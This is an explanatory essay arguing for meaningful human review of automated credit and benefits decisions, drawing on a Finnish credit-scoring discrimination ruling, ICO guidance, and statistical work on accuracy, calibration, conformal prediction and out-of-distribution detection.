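# Human review of AI decisions: why outliers and flawed design assumptions call for people who can overturn automated outputs

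## The argument for human review and the terms it uses

Human review of AI decisions means having a person examine an automated system's output about someone, with the power to replace it. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to sift job applications. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people a right to human review of some of these decisions. The case for review starts from the fact that a system that is right about most people will be wrong about some, so somebody has to be able to notice and correct the errors.

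In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he had no payment defaults in the company's own records or in the credit register, so a scoring service gave him points for his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Nobody at the company looked at his income, and the application didn't ask for it.

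A reviewer could have found financial evidence that the system missed, such as a steady salary or savings. The reviewer could also have questioned why the scoring counted a man's mother tongue against him. That objection applied to every Finnish speaker the company had scored, whereas a payslip would have changed the assessment of only this applicant.

The man had to go outside the company and complain to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to a tribunal. On 21 March 2018, the date given in the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, the tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. Its ruling concerned discrimination and did not establish that he would have repaid the loan. Nobody can now find out whether he would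 have, because he was refused it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The Finnish scoring was a simple *classifier*, a model that assigns each case to a category. Many classifiers come from machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts patterns from past examples instead of people writing the rules by hand. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used the example of a bank in its *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020). The bank gathers previous customers' age, income, occupation and location, along with whether each repaid. The algorithm builds a model from these records, and the model uses the same four details about a new applicant to produce a best guess at whether they will default.

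That guess is often a score, for example a 12% chance of default. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to pick a *threshold*, the cut-off between the applicants the bank refuses and those it accepts. A bank that refuses everyone above 10% would accept this customer on the same evidence if it raised its threshold to 15%. An *output* is whatever the system produces for a case, whether a score, a label, a recommendation or a finished decision.

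*Accuracy* is the share of cases a classifier gets right, and it can be high even when the system is useless. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the messages are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine email. It therefore helps to count two kinds of error separately. A *false positive* is a case the system flags although the condition is absent, and a *false negative* is a case it fails to flag although the condition is present. For a lender screening for default, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved borrower who defaults.

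Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default. The classifier flags 100 applicants, 70 of whom would have defaulted. It has missed 30 defaulters and turned away 30 sound borrowers, so it is right about 940 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 94%. Raising the threshold, so that only higher scores lead to refusal, may spare some of the 30 sound borrowers but will probably also let more defaulters through.

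(Which error hurts the applicant depends on what the system screens for. The ICO also describes a CV filter that looks for *qualified* candidates, and there the false negative is the one that costs a good candidate an interview.)

A score is also hard to dispute because it is a statistical estimate. A 12% chance of default isn't false just because the customer goes on to repay. The ICO therefore says that the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected does not cover a prediction score that the organisation treats as a prediction and not as a fact. An applicant who thinks his score is wrong may get nowhere by asking for a correction, and has more to gain by challenging the decision that the lender based on it.

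### Who decides, and when a person looks

A bank can let a classifier approve or reject loans by itself, or it can show the same classifier's output to a loan officer, who weighs it with other information and decides. However, Reuben Binns and Valeria Gallo warned in *Automated Decision Making*, a post from April 2019, that a decision still counts as solely automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, can lead to this.

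Human review takes two forms. In *review of every case*, a person examines each output before it takes effect. In *review on request*, the automated decision takes effect first, and a person examines it only if the individual challenges it. The ICO gives the two separate names in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM). It uses "human involvement" for people's role while the decision is being made, and "human intervention" for the review that someone can request afterwards. An organisation that spot-checks its own system has not provided human intervention in this sense, because the affected person did not request the check.

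The difference affects which errors a reviewer sees. A reviewer who checks every case sees both approvals and refusals, but one who waits for challenges sees almost only refusals, since people rarely contest a loan they got by mistake. At a lender, review on request therefore in practice corrects false positives, and only those that applicants contest. It also makes it harder to interpret the *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers *overturn*, or replace with a different decision. A system may still be good if reviewers overturn 30% of the refusals that customers contest, but it has a serious problem if they overturn 30% of everything it produces.

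### The argument Binns and Gallo made

Binns was the ICO's research fellow in AI, and Gallo was its technology policy adviser. In August 2019 they published a second post, *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, on systems that make decisions without human involvement. At the time, the ICO was developing a framework for auditing AI and wanted comments.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required organisations that make significant decisions by solely automated means to let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Binns and Gallo wrote that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures", and they took from European guidance the standard that a reviewer must have the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". They explained that a reviewer can find a mistake fairly easily in a system made of a few written if-then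 rules, because the reviewer can read the rules. A machine-learning system instead works from patterns in data, and even a highly accurate one, they wrote, "will occasionally reach the wrong decision in an individual case". They told organisations to expect that many challenges could be valid, and gave two reasons.

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Accurate systems still make errors in individual cases.
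2. Two particular sources of valid challenges are outliers and disputable design assumptions. An *outlier* is a person whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the data used to train the system. A *design assumption* is a choice made in building the system, such as the division of ages into bands, that could reasonably have gone another way.
3. A person who examines the case can recognise such errors.
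4. To correct them, that person needs the authority and capability to change the decision.

The conclusion is that people must be able to obtain a review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different decision. This is usually called *meaningful review*.

This numbered version of the argument is tidier than Binns and Gallo's own. They never state premise 3 outright, though their advice to organisations makes little sense without it. The law had already created the right to review, and they discussed outliers and design assumptions to persuade organisations to take challenges seriously. Anyone who uses the same points to justify the right itself goes further than they did.

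The word "particular" in premise 2 leaves room for other sources of error, and the Finnish applicant's case shows why that room is needed. He was probably not an outlier. The scoring service had group statistics for men, Finnish speakers and people of his age and district, but no information about his own finances. The decision to leave income out can count as a design assumption, and a highly disputable one. But often a reviewer just needs information that nobody collected. Binns and Gallo allow for this elsewhere in the post, where they ask the reviewer to assess any additional information the individual provides.

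### From blog post to guidance

The ICO copied the passage almost word for word into its draft guidance of February 2020, and from there into the 2023 edition. That edition has been under review since new UK data legislation arrived in June 2025. In November 2026, the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Binns and Gallo wrote in 2019 that not every challenge would be "valid", but that many could be. From the 2020 draft onwards, the sentence refers instead to challenges that "result in the decision being overturned". A challenge is valid if the person making it is right, but a reviewer may still reject a valid challenge or accept a mistaken one. The later sentence is therefore a prediction of what reviewers will do, and it is weaker evidence about how often the system errs.

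The ICO also relaxed its expectations for cases where reviewers keep changing decisions. In the post, organisations "will be expected to amend their systems", but in the guidance they should "consider how" they will do so.

Binns and Gallo point out that review can do more than help individuals, since the validity of a design choice may come into question only because somebody challenges a decision. They want organisations to record every challenge and its result, and they suggest adding the corrected decisions to new training data. In the Finnish case, one man's complaint ended a scoring practice that affected many others, but a reviewer with power over only his file could have granted the loan without changing the scoring. This may be why the post recommends that staff be able to escalate concerns as well as override the system.

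### What the text concedes

Binns and Gallo concede that not every challenge will succeed. Just before the two reasons, they make a harder concession, that errors "may not be easy for a human reviewer to identify, understand or fix". They later add that if a model combines hundreds of features in a complex, non-linear way, the affected person may have no idea which ones to object to, and that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex to review. This difficulty bears directly on premise 3.

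The 2020 draft added two drawbacks that the blog post had not mentioned. A reviewer may need more personal data to check an output, which erodes privacy, and human bias may come back in at the end of an automated process. In the Finnish case, a reviewer judging whether the man could pay would have wanted payslips or bank statements that the company had never held. A loan officer with a low opinion of young men from the countryside could have brought back the pattern that the tribunal prohibited.

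The loss of privacy is difficult to avoid, because the ICO also wants reviewers to look beyond the system's inputs. In its 2023 guidance, the ICO argues that reviewers who can use only the same data as the system are arguably not considering additional factors, so their review may not be meaningful enough. A lender that collects as little data as possible may therefore leave its reviewers with little to review. The ICO also holds that whether solely automated decisions carry more risk than partly automated ones depends on the circumstances.

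### Mathematical, empirical and moral premises

Premise 1 is essentially mathematical. If two applicants have identical records but one repays and the other defaults, a classifier that gives identical records the same label must be wrong about one of them. One has to measure how often this happens in a given population.

Premise 2 combines a statistical point, an empirical claim and a value judgement. A model trained on few people like the applicant has little data on which to base its prediction, which is the statistical point. The empirical claim is that outliers and disputed design choices account for many of the challenges that organisations receive, and Binns and Gallo offered no figures for this. The value judgement is in the phrase "could reasonably have gone another way".

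Premise 3 is entirely empirical. Whether people can pick out these errors may well depend on the material, such as a loan file or a medical scan. The part of premise 4 about authority is close to a truism, since a reviewer who cannot change a decision cannot correct it, but what makes a reviewer *capable* also has to be found out by observation.

None of this establishes the "must" in the conclusion without a moral premise, roughly that a person seriously affected by a decision is owed the chance to have a mistake about them corrected, even if that leaves others somewhat worse off. Binns and Gallo did not need to defend this premise, because the GDPR had already settled the matter for the organisations they were addressing. Without the moral premise, a lender could accept all four of the other premises and still reply that spending the money for reviewers on a better classifier would help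 more applicants.

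## Why an accurate classifier is still wrong about some people

Premise 1 is that accurate systems still make errors in individual cases. Accuracy is an average over many cases, so a high figure doesn't establish how well the classifier does on any one of them. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) points out that machine learning relies on averages throughout, since the usual algorithms learn by minimising average error and developers then report average performance. No one can list the exceptions in advance, because a developer who had such a list would correct the rule for the people on it.

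### What 97.9% accuracy can hide

Suppose a benefits office runs 100,000 claims through a fraud classifier, and 2% of the claims are fraudulent. The classifier catches 95% of the fraudulent claims and clears 98% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 1,960 | 96,040 | 98,000 |
| Total | 3,860 | 96,140 | 100,000 |

The classifier is right about 1,900 + 96,040 = 97,940 claims, which makes it 97.9% accurate. But 1,960 of the 3,860 claims it flags, or 51%, are honest, so an investigator who treated every flag as proof of fraud would be wrong about most of them.

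This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small percentage of the honest claims is about as many as nearly all of the fraudulent ones. The share of cases in which the condition is present is called the *base rate*. If the base rate were 20% instead of 2%, the same classifier would flag 19,000 fraudulent claims and 1,600 honest ones, and fewer than 8% of the flagged claims would be honest. A supplier who tests the system on a sample with plenty of fraud in it will therefore get a much rosier picture than the benefits office will. (As with the spam filter, a useless system would look good here: one that cleared every claim unread would be 98% accurate.)

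The office flags only 2% of honest claimants, but the 51% figure matters more for review on request, because the people who request a review are those who were flagged.

A classifier can also have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about much of a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the claims, 1% of the total, come from people with irregular seasonal earnings, and the classifier misjudges half of these claims but is right about 97.94% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 97.94% + 0.01 × 50% = 97.46%. If it were also right about 97.94% of the seasonal workers' claims, it would misjudge about 21 of them instead of 500, but its overall accuracy would be only about half a point higher.

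A test could easily miss this. In a random test sample of 1,000 claims, accuracy will typically vary by nearly half a percentage point by chance, and the sample will include only about ten seasonal workers. To find the problem, someone has to think to measure accuracy for that group separately.

### What a calibrated score leaves open

The usual test of a score is calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions as *calibrated* on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. People often use the word more narrowly, for sets of cases with the same score. If 1,000 borrowers each have a score of 20% and 200 of them default, the score is calibrated in both senses. Calibration shows, in Höltgen's words, "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones".

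Very different groups of borrowers could lie behind that 20%. All 1,000 could be equally risky, or 500 could have a risk of 5% and the other 500 a risk of 35%, or 200 could be certain to default and 800 certain to repay. In each case, the lender would see 200 defaults and the score would pass the test. A score that gave each of the 100,000 benefit claims a 2% risk of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but useless. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) makes the same point about medical AI, where calibration concerns groups of patients who receive the same output and doesn't guarantee the risk of any one of them.

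A lender can accept that an accurate classifier is wrong about some people. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on sets of outcomes that matter equally to the decision-maker, then the policy with the higher expected total value also delivers the higher actual total. A lender with 1,000 loans of the same size has no reason to care which 200 go bad, but each applicant cares a great deal about the decision on their only application.

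It isn't clear that an applicant has a single risk of their own, because everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with the chance that a woman called Alice will die within twelve months. A forecaster can quote the death rate of a group she belongs to, but another group would give a different answer. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid medical risk models can produce very different figures for the same patient.

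*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the popular idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. It argues that supporters of this idea move from a fact about a group to a probability for an individual without justifying the step. The statistician Philip Dawid is a little more hopeful. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he finds that a person's risk can be more or less uniquely determined once we fix the information it depends on, though typically nobody can compute it. With different information, the same person has a different risk.

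### Errors that more information would prevent

In the version where the 1,000 borrowers are really two groups of 500, suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. Using only the 20% score, it refuses all 1,000, including 800 who would have repaid. If it also asks for payslips, it learns that 500 applicants have steady salaries and a 5% risk, while the other 500 have insecure work and a 35% risk. It then lends to the first 500, of whom 25 default. It refuses the rest, of whom 325 would have repaid, so its errors fall from 800 to 350.

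They can't remove the remaining 350. Within each group the bank still has no idea who will default, and some defaults will follow from an illness or a redundancy that hasn't happened yet. More records of the same kind wouldn't have helped in the first place, either. A million past borrowers without payslips would have given the bank a more precise 20%, but no way of telling the two groups apart. Cen and Raghavan call this *partial observability*. Their example is a computer science department that admits graduate students purely on their undergraduate subject and grades, and so may turn away someone with another degree but years of relevant work. (They list other causes of error as well, including too few examples of a certain type of person.)

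Statisticians often call uncertainty *reducible* if more knowledge would remove it and *irreducible* if it would remain whatever anyone learned. The boundary between the two isn't firm. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted a roulette wheel well enough to use in casinos, even though people treat the wheel as pure chance because they can't predict it. In most real decisions, "irreducible" probably means that nobody could have obtained the missing information in time. In practice, a loan reviewer needs to know whether any obtainable document would move the applicant across the threshold.

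It is harder to say what makes an output *wrong* when it predicts something that hasn't happened yet. A benefit claim is already honest or fraudulent when the classifier sees it, and a reviewer with the right papers may be able to find out which. A loan default is still in the future when the bank decides. If the bank is wrong whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid, it makes 325 mistakes even with payslips in hand, and no reviewer can pick them out. The score could instead be called wrong for missing the applicant's true risk, but Dawid's analysis makes it doubtful that an applicant has a single true risk.

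The remaining, more modest standard is whether the evidence reasonably available supported the decision. By this standard the bank wrongly refused all 500 applicants with steady salaries, since their 5% risk was within its own limit. A reviewer would have been right to overturn even the refusals of the 25 who would have gone on to default, although the bank would have lost money on those loans.

### Why nobody can guarantee accuracy person by person

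The best-known attempt to attach a reliable margin of error to each person's prediction, using very few assumptions, is *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. The method outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

In the simplest version, the developer trains a model on half of the past cases and measures its errors on the other half. The developer then finds the margin that would have covered about 95% of those errors and puts it around every new prediction. This works with any model, good or bad, as long as the old and new cases come from the same source. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor using it to tell a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure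 by 10 to 15 units. For a loan, the prediction is a set that can contain "repays", "defaults" or both, and a set containing both doesn't help predict which will happen.

The share of cases in which the set contains the truth is its *coverage*. Write X for a person's features, Y for the outcome, C(X) for the set and α for the error rate the developer will accept. Conformal prediction then guarantees that

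P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This is also an average over people. Barber and colleagues note that the doctor's statements could be right 95% of the time overall and never right for patients under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives a milder example, with 99% coverage on easy cases and 50% on hard ones. The average would still be 95% if about 8% of the cases were hard.

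What a patient would want is the same guarantee among people exactly like them, for every possible set of features x:

P(Y is in C(x), given that X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

No method can usefully provide this guarantee for continuous features without making assumptions about the data. A method that always lists every possible outcome satisfies any guarantee, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, but its output is uninformative. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that if the outcome is a number, the predicted range has to be infinitely wide. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version that also covers classifiers. For a 95% guarantee, each possible answer has to be in the predicted set at least 95% of the time, so for a yes/no question the set contains both answers at least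 90% of the time.

The idea behind the proof is surprisingly simple. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short version, which goes roughly like this for a yes/no outcome:

1. Pick one applicant. If the features are continuous, the chance that any past applicant had exactly the same values is zero.
2. Imagine two worlds that are identical, except that in one of them everybody with exactly these values defaults, and in the other everybody with these values repays.
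3. The training data look the same in both worlds, because they contain nobody with these values. The method therefore behaves the same way in both.
4. To keep its guarantee in the first world, the method must include "defaults" at least 95% of the time. To keep it in the other, it must include "repays" at least 95% of the time. So it nearly always has to include both.

People with almost the same income and history tend to behave similarly, so a lender may object that neither world is plausible. That assumption is reasonable, and it helps. Lei and Wasserman show that if outcomes vary smoothly enough with the features, their method gets closer to the individual guarantee as the data grow. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption, and someone who challenges a decision may be saying that he is not like the people whose records resemble his. Real records also aren't strictly continuous,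 because forms round ages and incomes. Vovk notes that if many past applicants share a person's exact record, a method can use those cases alone. With several dozen features, hardly anyone will have such a match.

The theorem shows only that no one can certify from the data alone, person by person, that a classifier is right. It would hold even for a classifier that was right about everyone, so it does not establish that any classifier makes mistakes. The evidence that mistakes do occur comes from measured error rates and from people with identical records whose outcomes differ.

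### The guarantees that remain

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Errors then affect only 0.5% of people, so even if they all fell in one group of 10%, that group's error rate would be 5%. But the predicted ranges become very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

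Guarantees are possible for groups named in advance. A hospital could treat men under 25, men aged 25 to 35 and so on as separate populations and run the method on each. Each group needs enough past cases, so a fine division requires a lot of data. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the approach to a family of changes in the mix of people, also chosen in advance. These guarantees would help the seasonal workers in the benefits example only if someone had thought to include them.

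More recent work tries to limit how unevenly the errors fall. In *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) measure error rates across many neighbourhoods of similar cases. They mainly control the root mean square of those rates, which gives more weight to neighbourhoods with high error rates than an ordinary average does. If the root mean square is 5%, at most a quarter of the neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 10% or more.

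*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives a bound on how many people an ordinary 95% guarantee can fail badly. If α is the allowed average error rate, then for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of people have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, at least 90% of people have coverage of 50% or more, because if more than a tenth had error rates above 50%, they alone would push the average error above 5%. But for 95% of people, the formula gives a minimum coverage of zero, so it guarantees nothing for the worst-off 5%. A tighter version uses the variance of coverage between people. With a variance of 0.007, the lowest estimate in Colombo's tests on four public datasets, the minimum coverage for 90% of people rises from 50% to about 70%, before allowing for error in the variance estimate.

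*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the 95% guarantee is also an average over all the held-out samples the hospital might have drawn. An organisation that sets up its system once relies on a single sample, and an unlucky one can give poor coverage. For a target error rate of 5%, a simple formula of Vovk's gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 17% with 100 held-out cases, and below about 9% with 1,000.

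An organisation can still check for uneven coverage afterwards, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes with free software for this. The scores are no easier to determine precisely. For a yes/no outcome, statisticians call the probability among people with given features a conditional mean, and *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) cites similar impossibility results for confidence intervals around it.

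### Human decisions err too

Loan officers also turn away people who would have repaid, and most of the points above apply to officers too. An officer with the same file faces the same uncertainty about the future, and one who thinks that people in a certain trade tend to default is also relying on an average. Premise 1 is true of any way of making decisions under uncertainty, so it gives no reason to prefer a person's judgement to a classifier's.

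Cen and Raghavan accept that people rely on averages too, but argue that human mistakes are more varied. A CV that puts off one employer may appeal to another, whereas a popular hiring algorithm can reject the same applicant everywhere. This is a good argument against every employer using the same system, but a weaker one for human judgement, because employers can share a prejudice and several different algorithms might provide the variety just as well. It also concerns who suffers the errors more than how many there are.

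Premise 1 shows that a reviewer will have errors to find, but not that the reviewer will find them. In the benefits example, a reviewer who approved every flagged claim unread would clear all 1,960 honest claimants and reduce the total number of errors from 2,060 to 2,000, but every fraudulent claim would also get through. To do better, the reviewer has to distinguish the 1,960 honest claims from the 1,900 fraudulent ones that the classifier also flagged.

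## People who differ from the training data

Binns and Gallo expected some challenges to succeed because the person is an outlier, someone whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. The difficult word here is "circumstances". It can mean the details that the organisation recorded or everything that is true of the person, and someone can be ordinary in one sense and very unusual in the other. As a result, people use "outlier" for four different situations:

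- *A rare type.* The training data include people with similar recorded details, but only a few, like the seasonal workers in the benefits example.
- *Out of range.* The training data include nobody with similar details. An applicant has moved house twelve times in three years, say, and no past borrower moved more than four times.
- *A changed population.* The data described people well when the organisation collected them, but people have changed since. Before 2020 a gap in employment may have been a fair warning of default. After the lockdowns, many reliable borrowers had one.
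- *An unrecorded fact.* The recorded details are ordinary and the data include plenty of similar people, but the fact that matters isn't among those details. The applicant signed a contract for a permanent job yesterday, and the form didn't ask.

Let x again stand for the recorded details, y for the outcome, and u for a fact that the form left out. For a person of a rare type, few training cases lie near x, and for someone out of range, none do. In a changed population, either the mix of x or the probability of y given x has changed. When a fact is unrecorded, the model may have the probability of y given x exactly right, but the probability of y given both x and u is very different.

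The ICO's explanation for errors about outliers, a lack of data about similar people, applies only to people who are of a rare type or fall outside the range of the training data. A lender could have a million records of people with employment gaps and still misjudge such applicants because all the records are out of date.

A model can also judge an unusual person correctly. A surgeon with ten times the usual income is outside the range of a small-loan model's training data, but the model will probably be right to approve her. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests for outlier detectors, makes a related distinction. It separates 790 datasets of "semantic anomalies", cases that are odd because of what they mean, from 856 datasets with statistical outliers.

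### Four causes of exceptions

Cen and Raghavan list four causes of exceptions to a data-driven rule: sampling bias, model capacity, distribution shift and partial observability. They warn against assuming that exceptions are only the people whom the training data represent poorly. If they were, exceptions would be fairly predictable and therefore easy to handle.

*Sampling bias* produces rare types, such as a patient whose medical condition appears only once in a dataset about the general population. "Bias" is a slightly misleading word, because a representative sample will also contain few people with a rare condition. An algorithm that minimises average error can get that one patient wrong with almost no increase in the average.

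*Distribution shift* means that the people a model is used on come from a different distribution than the people in its training data. It includes changes in the population, and it can also put people outside the range of the training data. Cen and Raghavan give the example of an algorithm trained on US criminal justice data, which would probably do badly in the UK, where every case would look like an exception. *Partial observability* means that the data don't record some facts about a person.

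*Model capacity* doesn't correspond to any of the four situations. If the true relationship is a curve and the model can only fit a straight line, the model will be wrong about people at some points on the curve, however many of them are in the data. This error fits better under design assumptions than under outliers, because somebody chose the straight line and the people affected may be ordinary.

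The cause matters because the remedies can conflict. More records of the same kind would help with a rare type but not with an unrecorded fact. For that, the model needs more details about each person. But adding details makes people harder to match. Cen and Raghavan imagine a data scientist who adds a patient's height and weight for every year of life to a model that compares patients with similar past ones. The more details the model uses, the fewer past patients resemble the current one, and with enough detail almost everyone is a rare type.

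### How a model becomes confident about an unfamiliar case

Suppose a lender fits a simple model to its past borrowers, none of whom moved more than four times in three years. The lender then uses the model to assess an application from a nurse who has moved twelve times for agency contracts.

1. Past borrowers who moved more often also defaulted more often, so the fitted formula gives moves a positive weight. Say the formula is t = −3 + 0.8 × moves.
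2. For the nurse, t = −3 + 0.8 × 12 = 6.6.
3. The model converts t into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This gives 5% for someone who never moved, 55% for someone who moved four times, and 99.9% for the nurse.

The lender has never observed how people who have moved twelve times repay. But the formula has no term for the number of similar past cases, so a lack of evidence can't lower the figure. The straight line continues beyond the data, and the last step turns a large total into near-certainty. In this field, a model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its top answer. The model's confidence is therefore higher for the nurse than for anyone in its training data.

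Not every model extrapolates like this. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes/no questions, might put everyone with more than three moves in the same category. The nurse would then get the same score as a borrower who moved four times. That score would be less extreme, but the lender would still get no warning.

A common type of neural network behaves more like the straight line. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is a finite number of straight pieces joined together. Moving away from the data in one direction eventually leads to a piece that goes on forever. Within that piece, the score for each possible answer changes at a constant rate, so the lead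 of the answer whose score rises fastest keeps growing, and its probability approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two answers have exactly the same slopes there, which is nearly always true.

This theorem shows that high confidence is no evidence that the model's training data included similar people. It doesn't show that a slightly unusual applicant will get an overconfident score, because it is about inputs extremely far from the training data, and the details on a loan form have practical limits. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images either, because pixel values can't grow without limit.

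Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. In these networks, the influence of each training example fades with distance, so the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. They reduced overconfidence in ordinary networks by training them to give low confidence on images of random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose score grows much larger than the others as an input moves away from the data.

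### How well software detects unfamiliar cases

Researchers call the task of spotting such cases *out-of-distribution detection*. A detector scores how unfamiliar each case is. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

Some detectors measure how far a case is from the training data, for example by its average distance to the ten most similar training examples. Others treat low confidence as a warning sign, which would fail for the nurse. A third approach is to train several models separately and check whether their outputs differ. The outputs should be similar where there are many training examples, but far from the data, nothing in the training forces them to be.

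Detectors are very good at spotting cases far from the training data, but they can miss smaller differences. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested 24 detectors on intensive-care records from two large databases. One used a network that compresses each record and tries to rebuild it, which works badly for unusual records. When the unfamiliar patients came from the other database, this detector had AUROCs of 96.5% and 99.8% on the two databases. When the familiar patients were those over 70 and the detector had to pick out younger ones, the figures fell to 50.0% and 56.8%, about as good as guessing.

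Some of the confidence-based detectors did worse than guessing even on patients from the other database, because the networks were more confident about those patients than about familiar ones. The poor results on age may matter less, because a detector's AUROC doesn't show whether the model predicted death in hospital any less accurately for younger patients. If the model works equally well for people aged 65, there is no need to detect them.

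Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures have no simple fix. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of only 53.7%, because training had given the network no reason to develop features that separate dogs from cats. Detectors based on a model's confidence have a different flaw, because they measure its doubt about which label is right, not whether any label fits. Across 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They also gave suspicious scores to familiar images that showed several objects at once.

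Disagreement between models detects unfamiliar cases somewhat better. In tests reported in *probly* (2026), a group of separately trained networks clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images. But Li and colleagues point out that as the training data grow, the models converge and their disagreement fades, even though the world still has just as many unfamiliar cases. In their test, detection got worse as they added data. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found that how modellers obtain their range of predictions matters at least as much as the formula they use to measure disagreement.

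Most of this work is on images, but Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied tables of data, which are closer to what a lender or a benefits office has. They used models that predict from a set of labelled examples supplied with each new case. They were concerned that a detector may confuse a new person with a new *kind* of case. On a marketplace, for instance, a detector should flag a listing in a category missing from the examples, but not a new seller of shoes when the examples already include shoes.

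The detectors confused known categories from new sources with categories missing from the examples. In a gesture dataset, a model's median confidence was 98% for known gestures from familiar sources, 51% for known gestures from new sources, and 76% for a gesture missing from the examples. An alarm triggered by low confidence would therefore have gone off mainly for known gestures from new sources. Across 14 datasets, the average AUROC was 56.6% for confidence and 74.2% for distance to the nearest examples.

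Wu and colleagues' own method reached 81.8%. It leaves groups out of the examples in turn and records how their members score, which shows what harmless novelty looks like. This is a real improvement, but the method still ranks nearly one pair in five the wrong way round. On six of the datasets, eight existing detectors scored 5 to 16 points higher when the familiar cases in the test came from people or groups already among the examples. A lender can't count on that advantage, since most of its applicants are new.

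Organisations sometimes send uncertain cases to a person, but these results suggest that this filter would miss many outliers. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, a 2026 study of skin lesions, found that uncertainty flagged borderline cases but not images on which the model was confidently wrong.

### Why no detector finds an unrecorded fact

All of these detectors calculate their scores from the recorded details, the model and the training data. Two applicants with identical forms therefore get the same distance, confidence and disagreement scores, even if one signed a permanent contract yesterday and the other lost his job. Neither applicant looks unusual, because thousands of past borrowers filled in the form the same way.

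*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes a test of whether a person can add to an algorithm's prediction. For example, among patients with identical chest X-rays, some may have a collapsed lung and others may not. If a physician can tell them apart better than chance, the physician must have information that the X-ray lacks, perhaps from examining the patients.

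Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so the paper uses a looser condition. A group of cases S is *indistinguishable* to a set of models if no model f in the set makes predictions that vary with the outcome inside the group, beyond a small tolerance α:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within S.

Alur and colleagues then proved that if an expert's judgement Ŷ varies with the outcome Y inside such a group, a straight-line formula based on that judgement can predict the outcome better than every model in the set. Its average squared error is lower by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. In their X-ray task, human judgement was no better than the algorithms on average, but it could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

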